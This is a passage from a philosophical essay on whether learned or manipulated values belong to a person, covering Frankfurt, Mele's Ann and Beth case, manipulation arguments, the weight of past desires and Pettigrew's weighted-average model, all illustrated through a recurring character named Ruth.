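Byrnes and Pope seem to think their replies to Miller prove more than they do. Byrnes observes that he likes a certain chocolate, the Charles River, his neighbour Dani and perhaps 5,000 other things, and that there cannot be a gene for each, but Miller never claimed that every liking has its own gene. Pope argues that the human genome, at about three billion letters, is too small to specify most of what a brain contains, but a short program can produce a very long output. Miller thinks genes rely on regularities in the world, such as gravity or the presence of other people, to build specialised adaptations. Lungs, for example, will not grow properly without air, but it would be odd to say that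 they learned their structure from it.

### What would separate the two sides

Heritability alone will not settle the question, because both sides expect it. In *Heritability*, Byrnes repeats the sociologist Christopher Jencks's example of a society that despises red-haired children. Parents neglect them, schools discriminate against them, and they grow up with low test scores. Genes for red hair would then correlate with low scores, even though the low scores result entirely from how people treat the children.

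Finding a circuit that is alike in everyone and responds to thoughts of death, however a person got the idea, would be more direct evidence and would refute Turner. Genetic studies could also help by showing how specific the effects of particular genes are. If the variants associated with piety also made people more fearful or more sociable in general, they would probably be working through reward and temperament. Variants that affected only piety would favour Miller, though Byrnes expects such studies to give only modest help with mechanisms.

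Turner suggests a different test, using an invented example. Suppose adult frogs learn that a certain undercurrent is deadly, but they cannot see, hear or smell it. If genes can attach fear only to sensory or bodily signals, selection could not produce an inborn fear of that undercurrent, however many frogs it killed. He admits that such failures would be hard to notice, because biologists naturally study the dangers that animals do avoid.

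Fear of snakes may combine inborn and learned influences. Research suggests that people have an inborn tendency to pay attention to snakes, which makes it easy to learn that snakes are frightening. Psychologists had earlier thought that the fear itself might be inborn. An inborn tendency to notice snakes fits Turner's view well, since genes could specify a detector for a long, curving shape.

*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026), the most relevant recent work, reviews new atlases of cell types across the whole mouse brain. The atlases contain thousands of types, and the variety is greatest in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex has far more neurons than those regions but consists largely of repeated copies of the same few kinds of unit. Like Byrnes, Chen and Macosko propose that the brain has a general-purpose learning system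 and a steering system that evolution built piece by piece. In rodents, stimulating particular groups of cells in the steering system produces thirst, itching, nausea or something like the experience of isolation.

If Chen and Macosko are right, both sides have some support. The repeated structure of the cortex fits the idea that its content comes from experience. But the great variety of cells in the steering system suggests that the inborn drives are many and sophisticated, and Chen and Macosko include compassion, social bonding and curiosity among them. Their preprint has not passed peer review, and a count of cell types does not establish what the cells do. The proposal about compassion in particular goes well beyond what the atlases show.

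### How children take up their parents' values

Shard theory describes learning from rewards, but parents also explain, argue and set an example. ErisApprentice (2024) argues in *Shard Theory* that the theory's emphasis on context resembles what psychologists know about conditioning, but that the theory leaves out top-down influences on learning. For example, a child who hears that the neighbour's dog bites may avoid the dog without having been bitten.

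Developmental psychologists have long rejected the idea that parents simply transfer their values to their children. In 1994 Joan Grusec and Jacqueline Goodnow proposed that a child has to perceive accurately what the parent wants and also accept it, and that she can fail at either. Ruth's parents may have wanted her to serve her home town, while she understood them to mean that she should be useful to somebody. She would then have sincerely adopted a slightly different value from the one they were teaching. Or she may have understood them perfectly and thought the demand unfair. Grusec and Goodnow held that children are more likely to accept a value if it seems appropriate, if they are motivated to go along with it, and if they feel they arrived at it themselves.

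Elliot Turiel and his colleagues found that even young children usually think hitting someone would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, but see nothing wrong with breaking a rule about where to sit once the teacher drops it. If praise and punishment alone taught children right from wrong, one might expect them to treat the two rules alike whenever adults enforce them equally. Pope and Turner could reply that a child who hits someone also sees him cry, and learns from that without an adult teaching her.

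The same upbringing can affect two children differently. Grazyna Kochanska studied how toddlers develop a conscience, measuring, for example, whether they kept a rule when no adult was watching. For fearful children, gentle discipline predicted a stronger conscience later. For fearless children it made little difference, and a warm, secure relationship with the mother mattered more. Ruth's caution may therefore have affected how she learned from her parents as well as what she wanted. This makes it harder to attribute her values to genes or upbringing alone, and it may be one reason growing up in the same home does not make siblings more alike.

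Even if Ruth knew all of this about herself, she might not know which of her values are her own. On Pope and Turner's account, the process that gave her a love of music would have given her a craving for cigarettes just as easily. She also cannot rely on the feeling that she arrived at a value herself, because a skilful parent can produce that feeling on purpose.

Miller imagines someone whose values differ greatly from those one would predict from her genes and relatives. She may have heroically overcome her inherited inclinations through education, or a lifetime of propaganda may have alienated her from them. She learned her present values in either case, so knowing that she learned them is not enough to tell which description is correct.

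Pope and Turner regard moral reflection as a kind of deliberation among shards, so if Ruth tried to settle the question by reflecting on what she has learned, the standards she used would also have been shaped by past rewards. If being learned stopped a value from being hers, her verdict on that value would not be hers either.

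## Present endorsement against the right kind of history

If a learned value can still be one's own, perhaps what matters is whether the person endorses it now. On this structural view, Ruth need not find out whether her love of music came from hymns or from her genes to know whether it is her own. On the historical view she might have to, because how she acquired it matters too.

Most philosophers who argue about this write about moral responsibility. They want to know whether someone deserves praise or blame for acting on a value, which is not quite the same question as whether the value is hers. Their cases bear on both questions, but the two may have different answers.

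### Identifying with a desire

Harry Frankfurt began the modern debate in 1971 by pointing out that people have desires about their own desires. He was especially interested in what he called second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act.

He illustrated this with three drug addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but also wants to abstain, and he wants to act on the desire to abstain. When he takes the drug anyway, his craving moves him against his will. The wanton addict may have the same two desires, but he does not care which one he acts on. The willing addict is glad of his craving. According to *Frankfurt's Theory*, he would do whatever was necessary to get it back if a desire to abstain took over. He is as addicted as the others, but he identifies with his craving, and for Frankfurt that makes it his own.

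On this view, Ruth does not have to embrace every influence on her, as she would have to at one of Hanson's extremes. She can disown a craving for cigarettes and keep her love of music, even if the same kind of learning produced both.

Gary Watson agreed that ownership depends on how a person's attitudes fit together, but in 1975 he proposed a different test, based on the distinction between what people merely want and what they judge worth wanting. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet but see nothing good in doing so. For Watson, a desire is fully the agent's own if it fits her evaluative judgements, meaning her considered view of what makes a life good and defensible.

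The two tests can give different results. Ruth's grudge against her brother is hers by Frankfurt's test, since she endorses it wholeheartedly. If she also thinks that holding grudges wastes one's life, the grudge fails Watson's test. Watson later conceded that people sometimes throw themselves into things simply because they are thrilling, even though they would not defend them as best, and it would be odd to tell such a person that her enthusiasm is not her own.

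### The regress and wholeheartedness

Suppose Ruth wants to play music for a living, and wants this desire to win out over her sense of duty. It isn't clear why her second-order desire should decide which of the other two is hers. She might be as indifferent to it as the wanton is to his craving. If it counts only because she identifies with it, she seems to need a third-order desire, and then a fourth. Frankfurt had tried to explain identification by means of higher-order desires. Watson (1982), in *Free Will*, objects that these are just more desires, and that any special authority they have comes from the person identifying with them.

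Watson's own test avoids the regress only if a person's evaluative judgements are clearly hers. But Ruth might catch herself judging music frivolous, in her father's words, and wish she didn't. She would then have the judgement without endorsing it.

Frankfurt replied in stages, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *State of the Art* sets out. In 1987 he said that a person identifies with a desire if she has an unopposed higher-order volition in its favour and judges that further deliberation would not change her mind. He compared her to someone checking a sum, who can stop without being arbitrary once he is confident that another check would give the same answer. But an addict who has wearily given up fighting his craving also meets this condition, because nothing in him opposes it any more. Frankfurt therefore added that identification must be active. The person has to stand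 behind her will wholeheartedly, as something she determines rather than something that happens to her.

This stops the regress, because being wholehearted means having no unresolved conflict, rather than having yet another desire. In *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Bas Peeters grants this but still finds Frankfurt's notion of identification too demanding as a criterion of personhood, and his later notion of satisfaction too weak. The same two worries arise about ownership. Ruth at forty is not wholehearted, because she suspects she would want something else if she knew more. If ownership required wholeheartedness, neither her music nor her medicine would yet be fully hers. The requirement may also be too weak, since someone who has never heard of an alternative can be wholehearted without any effort.

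### Ann and Beth

Watson also saw a problem for Frankfurt's account. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, the state conditions its citizens from infancy to like the lives it has planned for them. Watson suggests that these citizens might have perfectly effective second-order volitions. They might equally judge their lives to be good, so the problem affects Watson's own account as much as Frankfurt's, as he admits in a note.

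Frankfurt held that if someone acts on a desire he endorses without reservation, and the desire is well integrated with the rest of his mind, then for purposes of responsibility "it really does not matter how he got that way". He accepted that even someone given a whole new character by a manipulator is responsible for what he does with it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his reason is that circumstances beyond our control shape all of us anyway, and it is irrelevant whether they come from natural forces or other people's designs.

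On his view, ownership is like weight, which an object has regardless of how it acquired it. For a historical theorist, it is more like being a sunburn, since a burn that looks and feels the same is not a sunburn unless the sun caused it.

The best-known case for the historical view is Alfred Mele's, which Cyr quotes at length in *Manipulation and Constitutive Luck*. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has refined over many years. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. Without telling either of them, he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same hierarchy of values and erase any competing values. Beth becomes Ann's "psychological twin" in the relevant respects. Cyr supposes that Beth then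 stays at the office into the evening to review a manuscript, which she would never have done before.

Beth passes every structural test that Ann passes. She identifies with her love of work and judges it good. Many people still feel that Ann's values are her own and that Beth's are not. If they are right, the difference must lie in how the two women got their values.

Mele needed a principle to explain this, and Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, sets out the one he developed. A person counts as compelled to have a value, and so does not have it autonomously, if two things are true:

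- She came to have it in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, such as her ability to assess and revise her values.
- As a result she is practically unable to shed it. Her own psychology prevents her from bringing about the conditions in which she could give it up, and they will not come about otherwise.

Mele added two exceptions. The bypassing does not count if the agent arranged it herself, for example by paying a hypnotist to make her enjoy exercise. It also does not count if she has, or used to have, other attitudes that would support identifying with the new value, unless those attitudes are also unsheddable and came from bypassing she did not ask for.

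Neither clause would be enough alone. A devoted father may be unable to stop caring about his children, but his love is no less his own. A value that someone implanted in Ruth's mind overnight would be much less troubling if she could examine it the next morning and give it up. Beth meets both clauses, because the brainwashers never engaged her reasoning and they removed the values that might have led her to reject the new ones.

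A good history may not be enough either. Mele describes Alice, an addiction specialist who decides after careful thought to make herself a heroin addict to study the experience. She later judges the experiment too dangerous but cannot get rid of the craving, so she no longer has it autonomously, even though she acquired it autonomously. Weimer goes further and requires that a person be able to notice when a value needs rethinking. Suppose that on the eve of his trial Martin Luther had received reliable evidence that a translator had recently inserted the biblical passages behind his reforms. If his commitment left him unable to take in the evidence, it would be doubtful whether he still controlled that commitment. Weimer accepts the historical view, but a structural theorist could also adopt this requirement, since it concerns what a person can do now.

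### Would she resist the way it was formed?

John Christman proposed letting the person judge her own history. In his 1991 version, a value is autonomous if she approved of the process that produced it, or would have approved had she attended to it, and if that approval was not due to irrationality or a lack of self-awareness. In 2007 he changed the test to whether she would feel alienated from the value after sustained critical reflection on it in light of how it arose.

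Suppose Ruth learns that her mother used to tell her God would take her brother if she skipped her prayers. She may be appalled by the method and still be glad of her faith. Her faith would fail the 1991 test, because she rejects the process, but pass the 2007 test, because she does not feel alienated from the result. If she can no longer pray without resentment, her faith would fail both tests.

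Beth's case is a problem for the later version. Weimer objects that a person's response to this kind of reflection depends on her present mental structure, and the brainwashers have already changed Beth's. If someone told her what the dean did, she might well thank him. The 1991 version does better if the judge is Beth as she was the day before, since she would certainly have objected. But that makes it harder to explain why a person who has since changed for good reasons should still be judged by standards she has outgrown.

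Beth's case is far-fetched, but people often come to want only what they can get. Jon Elster named this after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Philosophers call the results adaptive preferences. For example, a girl whose family sends only its sons to school may think by the age of twenty that schooling is unimportant for women, and have no wish for it. If she is wholehearted about this and it is her considered judgement, then on the structural view the preference is hers.

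Mele's condition does not clearly disqualify the preference of a woman who stopped wanting an education because nobody would give her one. Elster thought such preferences form without the person's awareness, which sounds like bypassing, but the woman might well give hers up if a school opened next door, in which case she can shed it. Christman's test seems to identify the right worry, since she might turn against the preference if she realised why she had it.

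Or she might shrug, which is more likely the more thoroughly her upbringing worked. A defender of the test can answer that her reflection doesn't count if her upbringing has distorted it, but he then has to say which upbringings distort reflection without assuming that her view of schooling is wrong. Not every adaptation is suspect, either. A violinist who loses her hearing and comes to love gardening has adapted to what she can have, but few people would say that this love isn't hers.

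Ruth's case could involve sour grapes too. Perhaps the hospital in her home town turned her down twice, and country practice began to look dull only afterwards. On reflection, she might decide that the refusals gave her time to discover how much she loved music, or she might admit that she has been consoling herself. Both responses are possible given the same history, and it seems right that whether her values are her own should depend on which one she gives. That is the strongest point in favour of Christman's test, and it also brings him quite close to the structural view.

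### Agents with no past

If values must have the right kind of history to be someone's own, a person with no history should have no values of their own. Philosophers test this claim with instant agents, who come into existence fully formed. Michael McKenna's example is Suzie Instant, who was created a moment ago as a healthy thirty-year-old woman with memories of a life she never led. Cyr makes her a duplicate of Ann, so she too stays late to review a manuscript.

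McKenna uses Suzie to defend Frankfurt's view. If Suzie can act freely on values that somebody else gave her a moment ago, it is hard to see why Beth cannot, since both have values they did nothing to shape.

How much this weakens the historical view depends on what kind of history the view requires. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza defend a positive condition, which requires responsible agents to have a certain kind of past. Such agents must have taken responsibility for the "mechanism" that produces their actions, such as their ordinary practical reasoning. To do this, a person must see that her choices affect the world, accept that others may fairly respond to her with attitudes such as gratitude and resentment, and base these beliefs appropriately on her evidence. Beth fails this condition because she acts from a mechanism that the brainwashers produced and that she never made her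 own. Suzie fails it because she has no past experience to serve as evidence.

In *Moral Responsibility*, Mele (2025) prefers a negative condition, on which responsible agents must lack a certain kind of past. It covers someone who was responsible for long-standing values that ruled out even wanting to do a certain thing, until manipulators suddenly replaced them, without his consent, with values that make the act attractive. On Mele's view, he is not responsible for the act if he cannot bring himself to refrain, or could refrain only because of values that the manipulators also gave him. Beth's case is of this general kind, but Suzie's is not, because nobody took any values away from her.

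Mele imagines instant agents called "minutelings", cloned bodies that lie unconscious for years, receive a copy of a real person's whole psychology and then live for at most a minute. He says he is agnostic about whether a minuteling is responsible for the one decision it has time to make. He only wants a condition for responsibility that would still hold if it were.

He also argues against the positive condition without relying on instant agents. Phil is a kind man who believes, on philosophical grounds, that nobody ever deserves praise or blame. One night surgeons implant the opposite belief, without drawing on anything in his experience. The next morning he helps to build a house for charity, as he often does at weekends, and this time he thinks he deserves some credit. Phil did not acquire this view of himself from his evidence, but few readers would conclude that he deserves no credit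 for the house.

The negative condition also seems better suited to ownership. If Suzie's values are not her own, it is hard to say what would be, because she has no other standpoint from which they could be alien. Beth once had such a standpoint. McKenna might reply that Beth no longer has it, and that its loss is now only a fact about the past. The two sides disagree here because the historical theorist thinks that a fact about the past is what matters.

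### Children and converts

Cyr's case against the historical view relies on the fact that everyone was once a child, not on hypothetical instant agents. He borrows Thomas Nagel's term "constitutive luck" for luck in being the kind of person one is. Anyone who is responsible for anything must have performed a first action for which she was responsible. Cyr argues that her character at that time was entirely a matter of constitutive luck, because she had not yet done anything that could make her responsible for it. So people can be responsible while acting from a character that is pure luck. Beth's new character is also pure luck for her, and Cyr sees no relevant difference, so he concludes that she can be responsible too.

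He develops the point by comparing two small boys. Little Tony is kind to his sister, and this is the first thing he has ever been responsible for doing. Little Anton does the same thing and is exactly like Tony, except that somebody has just manipulated him into having Tony's values. It is hard to justify crediting Tony and not Anton when neither is responsible for what he is like.

Mele answers that ordinary children already have some control over their values. Even before they are old enough for praise and blame, they learn from what happens when they share or snatch, and they adjust. In his 2025 paper, he imagines a nice boy called Mickey who wakes up with the values of a little rascal because manipulators swapped his values while he slept. If Mickey gleefully does something unkind that morning, it seems unfair to blame him. Cyr disagrees in *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*.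 He thinks that if a child is not responsible for the early steps that shaped his character, it makes no difference to the child's luck whether he or somebody else took them.

Cyr's reply is fairly strong on responsibility but weaker on ownership, because a value could start to become a child's own through trial and error before anyone could fairly blame him for it. At six, Ruth was not responsible for her love of singing, but she had tried it, liked it and gone back to it. Beth did not develop her new devotion to work this way.

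McKenna suggests a compromise that he calls Little Agent Internalism. Under this view, it does not matter how children acquire their first values, although some values may be so bad that they impair moral agency. Mele disagrees about Mickey but points out that the proposal is compatible with his own condition, which applies only to people who already have long-standing values.

Adults can also change without controlling the change. Nomy Arpaly, whom Cyr quotes, mentions party-goers who become contented hard workers and put the change down to age, and people who start to value parenthood the moment an unwanted child is born. Others find or lose religion after extreme loneliness. None of them reasoned their way to the new value, and some could not now give it up. Mele's condition therefore seems to imply that a mother's sudden love for her baby may not be her own. His second exception helps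 if she already had attitudes that support this love, such as a general tenderness towards children. But if she had none, the historical theorist must either deny that the love is her own or explain how her case differs from Beth's.

The one difference Arpaly sees is that somebody violated Beth's autonomy, but she denies that this stops Beth from being responsible for what she does. Beth could therefore be answerable for her late nights at the office even though the values behind them are not yet fully hers. Some of the disagreement between Frankfurt and Mele may come from treating responsibility for an action and ownership of the values behind it as one question.

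Cyr thinks history can reduce responsibility but cannot remove it, a view he calls history-sensitive structuralism. On this view, Beth is responsible for reviewing the manuscript, but only slightly, like a child at the start of its moral life. Ann is much more responsible because she has had some control over what she is like. Beth can gradually catch up by reflecting on and reshaping her values. Other structural theorists go further. Manuel Vargas says that if manipulators made Beth evil for a single day, she would be responsible for the evil she did that day.

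Cyr argues that treating responsibility as a matter of degree explains cases that an all-or-nothing condition cannot. In one of Mele's examples, Carl has given up snacks but sometimes gives in to an urge. A manipulator flashes a subliminal message that produces a similar urge, and Carl eats. Mele agrees that Carl is probably still responsible. But the interference could become steadily more powerful over a series of cases leading from Carl to Beth, and it is implausible that responsibility vanishes at a particular point in the series. Mele also grants that after a year Beth might embrace her new values and become responsible for acting on them, and a gradual recovery is easier to explain if responsibility comes in degrees.

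Ownership could come in degrees for the same reason. Ruth's love of music would be more her own now than when she was six, because she has tested it against medicine and kept it. Her caution would be less her own if she has never examined it. This fits ordinary judgements well, though it won't satisfy someone who thinks Beth's new values are not hers at all on the first morning.

### The goddess and the zygote

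All these cases interfere with someone who already exists or leave out her past. Mele also devised one in which the past looks normal. A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to occur thirty years from now. She lives in a deterministic universe, where the state of the world at one time and the laws of nature together settle everything that happens later, and she knows enough to work out the consequences of anything she does. She assembles a zygote, atom by atom, and places it in a woman called Mary. It grows into Ernie, who has an ordinary childhood, reflects on his values and becomes a thoughtful, self-controlled adult. Thirty years later he deliberates carefully and does what Diana planned.

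The argument's first premise is that Ernie does not act freely and is not responsible, because of how Diana produced his zygote. The second is that no difference between Ernie's origin and that of any other person in a deterministic universe matters to freedom or responsibility. If both premises are true, nobody in such a universe is free or responsible. Mele presents this as a challenge to compatibilists, who hold that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true, but he has not endorsed its conclusion.

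Historical conditions don't help here, because nobody bypassed Ernie's capacities or erased his values, and he could take responsibility for his own reasoning as he grew up, as Fischer and Ravizza require. Compatibilists of both kinds therefore have to reject one of the premises. Those who give what McKenna calls a hard-line reply deny that Ernie is unfree. Mele thinks a compatibilist should say this, and it is much easier to say of Ernie than of Beth. Those who give a soft-line reply look for a difference between Diana's design and ordinary causes.

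The obvious difference is that Diana had a plan. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (Buckareff, 2025) describes a group of replies along these lines. In effect, Ernie carries out Diana's intention, whereas someone shaped by impersonal causes carries out only his own.

Buckareff uses a related idea against Derk Pereboom, who has a similar argument with four cases. In each, a man called Plum murders a woman for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists press a button just before he deliberates to make his reasoning more selfish. In the second, they created him and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time. In the third, strict training at home and in his community made him reason that way. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. Pereboom says that Plum is not responsible in the first case, finds no difference between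 neighbouring cases that could change the verdict, and concludes that Plum is not responsible in the fourth either.

Buckareff thinks the argument fails at its first case. Philosophers of action have long discussed a neurophysiologist who reads a person's intentions and produces the matching movements in his body. Most agree that these movements are not the person's actions, because his intentions produce them only through somebody else's decision. Buckareff argues that the button works in the same way. If he is right, Plum does not act intentionally when he makes his decision in the first case, so no conclusion about him carries over to ordinary people. But this reply applies only to direct interference. Buckareff sets aside the zygote argument, in which Diana never interferes with Ernie after she has made him.

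Pereboom answers those who rely on the manipulator's plans by imagining a machine that came into existence by chance and does to Plum what the neuroscientists do. He thinks Plum would be no more responsible in that case. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, discuss a similar pair of cases. Sweet Sally is one of the kindest people on earth until psychologists secretly give her a killer's values, and the next day she murders her neighbour. Natalie is just as sweet until a freak electromagnetic effect transforms her. If Natalie's new values are as alien as Sally's, then bypassing explains why, and the psychologists' intentions are not essential. De Marco and Cyr add new cases that raise further problems for views focused on the manipulator.

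Parents raise a different problem. Ruth's parents meant her to be pious and dutiful, and they worked at it for years. If another person's plan to produce a value stopped it from being one's own, Ruth would own less of her character than a child who grew up neglected. A soft-line theorist can rightly answer that parents, unlike Diana, cannot guarantee the result, and that Ruth had many chances to resist. But this answer depends on the control Ruth had as she grew up rather than on her parents' plan, and a historical theorist like Mele was already relying on that control.

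### What each side must accept

A structural theorist has to say that Beth's values are her own on the first morning. The theorist can call what the dean did a serious wrong, but cannot say that he left her with values that are not hers, because she fully endorses them. The theorist must say much the same about the young woman who sees no point in school, provided that her attitudes are coherent. Cyr avoids the most extreme form of this conclusion by treating Beth as only slightly responsible, but he thereby admits that history matters.

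The historical theorist has to accept that two people can now think and feel exactly alike when only one of them has values of her own, and that neither could tell by introspection which one she was. He also has to explain why a sudden conversion differs from brainwashing, and how a child's first values become her own when she has nothing earlier to judge them by. If he relies on a negative condition, he may have to accept that Suzie's values are her own a second after someone created them.

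On the structural view, Ruth can settle whether her sense of duty is her own by thinking harder about what she wants, though she has yet to do so. That may not be enough on the historical view, because the answer could depend on what her parents did when she was four, which she may no longer be able to find out.

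## The claims of earlier selves

When she was twenty, Ruth vowed to go home and practise medicine. She no longer wants that life, and it isn't obvious whether having once wanted it gives her any reason to lead it.

The philosopher Richard Brandt thought that past wants give people no such reasons. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he imagined a six-year-old boy who decides that he wants to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday. If he doesn't want to go when he turns fifty, hardly anyone would say he should go anyway. Brandt concluded that people can ignore their past wants when working out what would be best for themselves.

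The example is persuasive, but perhaps for reasons that don't apply to Ruth. A six-year-old knows very little about being fifty, and not much depends on a roller-coaster ride. The boy also probably assumed he would still like roller coasters. If asked whether he wanted the ride even if he would hate it, he might well have said no.

### Parfit on past desires

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) calls a desire like the boy's conditional on its own persistence. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises usually wants to only if she still feels like it then. Once such a desire has gone, it has no further claim on her. Many desires for things people expect to enjoy are like this, because they won't enjoy them once the desire has faded.

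Other desires are not conditional in this way. A traveller who hears a stranger on a train describe her ambitions may want her to succeed, even though he knows he will soon stop thinking about her. He wants her to succeed even if he no longer cares by then. People who expect death to be the end of them also have desires about what happens afterwards, and those desires cannot depend on their still being held at the time.

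Parfit's main example is a man who spends fifty years trying to save Venice and paying into a fund for it. His two strongest desires are that Venice survive and that he be one of those who saved it, and he wants both to happen even if he later stops caring. Then, with only a few years left to live, he develops a new passion and does stop caring. If past desires count as much as present and future ones, and strong desires count for more when they last longer, his fifty years of wanting to save Venice could outweigh everything he will want from now on, and it would be irrational for him to stop paying. Parfit expects this conclusion to embarrass those who think that a rational person does whatever best fulfils the desires of her whole life.

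They can reply that the man changed his mind. A desire often depends on a judgement about what is worth wanting, and someone who now rejects the judgement can reasonably ignore the desire. If Ruth now thinks country practice was never as worthwhile as she believed at twenty, she can set her old ambition aside.

But people also lose desires without changing their minds about what is worthwhile. Between the ages of seven and twenty-four, Parfit most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted to be one even if he later came to prefer another career. He lost the desire without coming to think any less of poetry. If past desires count, he has a strong reason to write poems he doesn't want to write, which he thinks most people would find hard to believe.

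A change of values can also be a change for the worse. Parfit allows that someone who sees the loss of her ideals as a corruption should give more weight to what she used to value. But in that case she still believes what she used to believe, even if she cares less. If Ruth thinks she was right at twenty and has since grown lazy, her reason to go home comes from what she believes now.

Parfit uses these cases to argue against the idea that prudence requires equal concern for every part of one's life. If Ruth can ignore a desire because she no longer has it, it is hard to see why she must respect one she does not have yet. Parfit borrows Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values spontaneity and frequent risks but expects to value security, status and wealth in twenty years. Equal concern would require him to give those future values, which he now finds worthless, the same weight as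 his present ones. Parfit thinks this is clearly irrational and perhaps impossible.

Parfit argues that the possibility of being mistaken gives Ruth no special reason to consult herself at twenty. He takes seriously the worry that it is arrogant to assume that one's present values are the right ones. But if Ruth should doubt her present values because she might be mistaken, she should give weight to the values of everyone who is as likely to be right as she is.

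### Projects and the time of the benefit

Dale Dorsey, who defends the claims of past selves, distinguishes long-term projects from pleasures. Nothing Ruth does now can improve a pleasure she had or missed at twenty. But a project takes years, and what she does now can affect whether her earlier efforts succeeded. On Dorsey's view, long-term projects therefore give people reasons at later times in a way that pleasures do not. The boy had not been working towards the roller-coaster ride, so Dorsey can agree with Brandt about that case and still think that the man who worked for Venice has some reason to go on.

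Dorsey claims that the success of Ruth's earlier work is itself one of the things at stake in her choice. Going home will not give her back her years at medical school, but if Dorsey is right, going home for the sake of that work does not commit the sunk cost fallacy, which is to let past costs distort a choice about future gains. The more serious difficulty is that Ruth would have to spend the rest of her working life on a project in which she has no interest.

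Donald Bruckner also defends the satisfaction of past desires. In *Present Desire Satisfaction and Past Well-Being* (2013), he argues that getting today what one wanted years ago can affect how well one was doing then. On this view, if Ruth goes home, she benefits at twenty, which explains how the benefit could be real even though she feels no better for it at forty.

Choo (2025), in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, denies that there is any such benefit. At twenty-one, Gary loves Japanese culture and joins a Japanese company in the hope of living in Japan. By his late twenties he has lost interest, though he doesn't dislike the country, and when he is thirty the company posts him there for two years. Choo thinks that living in Japan does Gary no good in itself. It does not benefit him at thirty, because he no longer wants it, and a thing cannot be good for someone at a time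 when he is indifferent to it. It does not benefit him at twenty-one either, because he is not yet living there.

Choo accepts some gaps in time between wanting something and its happening. At university, Helen sings karaoke without caring whether she sings well. At fifty, she takes up singing seriously and wishes she had sung well back then. If she did, Choo counts this as good for her at fifty, because by then she has the desire and what she wants has already happened. He admits that not everyone shares his judgements about both cases.

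Gary's case is a good objection to the view that all past desires count. It is less effective against Dorsey, because Gary hoped to live in Japan but did not spend decades working towards it. The case of the man who worked for Venice is harder to dismiss. If the city sinks the year after he loses interest, it seems natural to say that his life's work failed, and odd to deny that this is a misfortune for him because he had since taken up something else. But even if it would be a misfortune, it does not follow that he must keep paying. He may have some reason to continue and much better reasons to stop.

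### Faith and the pill

In another of Dorsey's cases, Faith, a highly regarded Air Force pilot, has long wanted to be an astronaut and has the skill and training for it. She can either take the last set of tests or take a pill that will permanently replace her ambition with a preference for remaining a pilot on Earth. Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change*, reports that Dorsey accepts that she would be equally well off either way but thinks it would be imprudent to take the pill. Remaining a pilot would become good for her only because she had taken it. Dorsey holds that a fact that is a reason only if someone performs an act cannot count in favour of that act, since otherwise an act could create its own justification.

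Heathwood finds this judgement appealing but rejects it. He suspects that three things distort people's reactions to the case: their dislike of mind-altering pills, how long Faith has had her ambition, and the fact that being an astronaut seems a greater achievement than being a pilot.

He changes the case to remove them. Suppose Faith would come to prefer remaining a pilot if she thought about it a little longer. She already has all the relevant information, and the life of a pilot would just strike her as newly appealing. Dorsey's principle seems to imply that it would be a mistake for her to go on thinking, which is hard to accept. In another example, Riesen has to paint his house white or grey. He prefers white but would prefer grey if he mulled it over, and he will be happy with whichever he picks. Heathwood thinks it makes no difference to Riesen's interests whether he stops now or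 carries on thinking.

His final case is the most damaging to the principle. Steven is severely depressed and lives in Fargo, North Dakota, where he will stay for life. Either of two drugs would cure him completely, but one would also make him prefer cold weather and the other warm weather. At present he doesn't care about the weather. He should obviously take the drug that will make him like the cold. Yet he will like the cold only if he takes that drug, so Dorsey's principle excludes the fact that makes it the better choice.

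These cases do not settle what Faith should do. Steven has no present preference that the drug would override, and Riesen's preference about paint is hardly a value. The variant in which Faith thinks for longer is closer to the original case, but thinking uses her capacities for assessing her values, and the pill would bypass those capacities, much as the dean's brainwashers bypassed Beth's. A reader could therefore agree with Heathwood that Faith would be just as well off as a pilot and still object that the pill would leave her with an ambition that was not her own. Heathwood could accept this objection, since his claim is only about what is in her interest.

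### Pettigrew's weighted average

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) proposes giving past values some weight, rather than full weight or none. He treats a person as a group made up of her selves at different times, and her decision as one made for the group. In a summary of the idea for Open for Debate, also titled *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), he adds that the current self has the power to decide for now and will later pass it on to the next self.

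Each self has a utility for each outcome, which is a number representing how strongly that self wants it. The person gives each self a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to 1, and takes the weighted average:

*U* = *w*₁*U*(past) + *w*₂*U*(present) + *w*₃*U*(future)

She should choose the option with the highest average. If she is unsure what an option will lead to, she works out the average for each possible outcome, multiplies it by the probability she gives that outcome, and adds up the results. She bases these probabilities only on her present beliefs. Pettigrew reasons that her present beliefs should already take account of what she learned in the past, but that the same is not true of her values.

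Suppose Ruth is choosing between going home to practise medicine (A) and making a living from music (B). The "later" column shows the score Ruth would give each life if she were living it.

| Option | Ruth at twenty | Ruth now | Ruth later | Average with weights 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | Average with weights 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: medicine at home | 8 | 5 | 4 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| B: music | 2 | 6 | 7 | 5.5 | 5.0 |

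With the first set of weights, going home (A) scores (0.2 × 8) + (0.5 × 5) + (0.3 × 4) = 5.3 and music (B) scores 5.5, so Ruth should choose music. If she moves a tenth of the total weight from her future self to her past self, going home wins by 5.7 to 5.0, even though only her twenty-year-old self favours it. She now prefers music and would be happier with it later. If her present self keeps half of the weight, going home wins once her past self has more than about 0.22. On Brandt's view the past self should have no weight, so music wins whatever the other two weights are.

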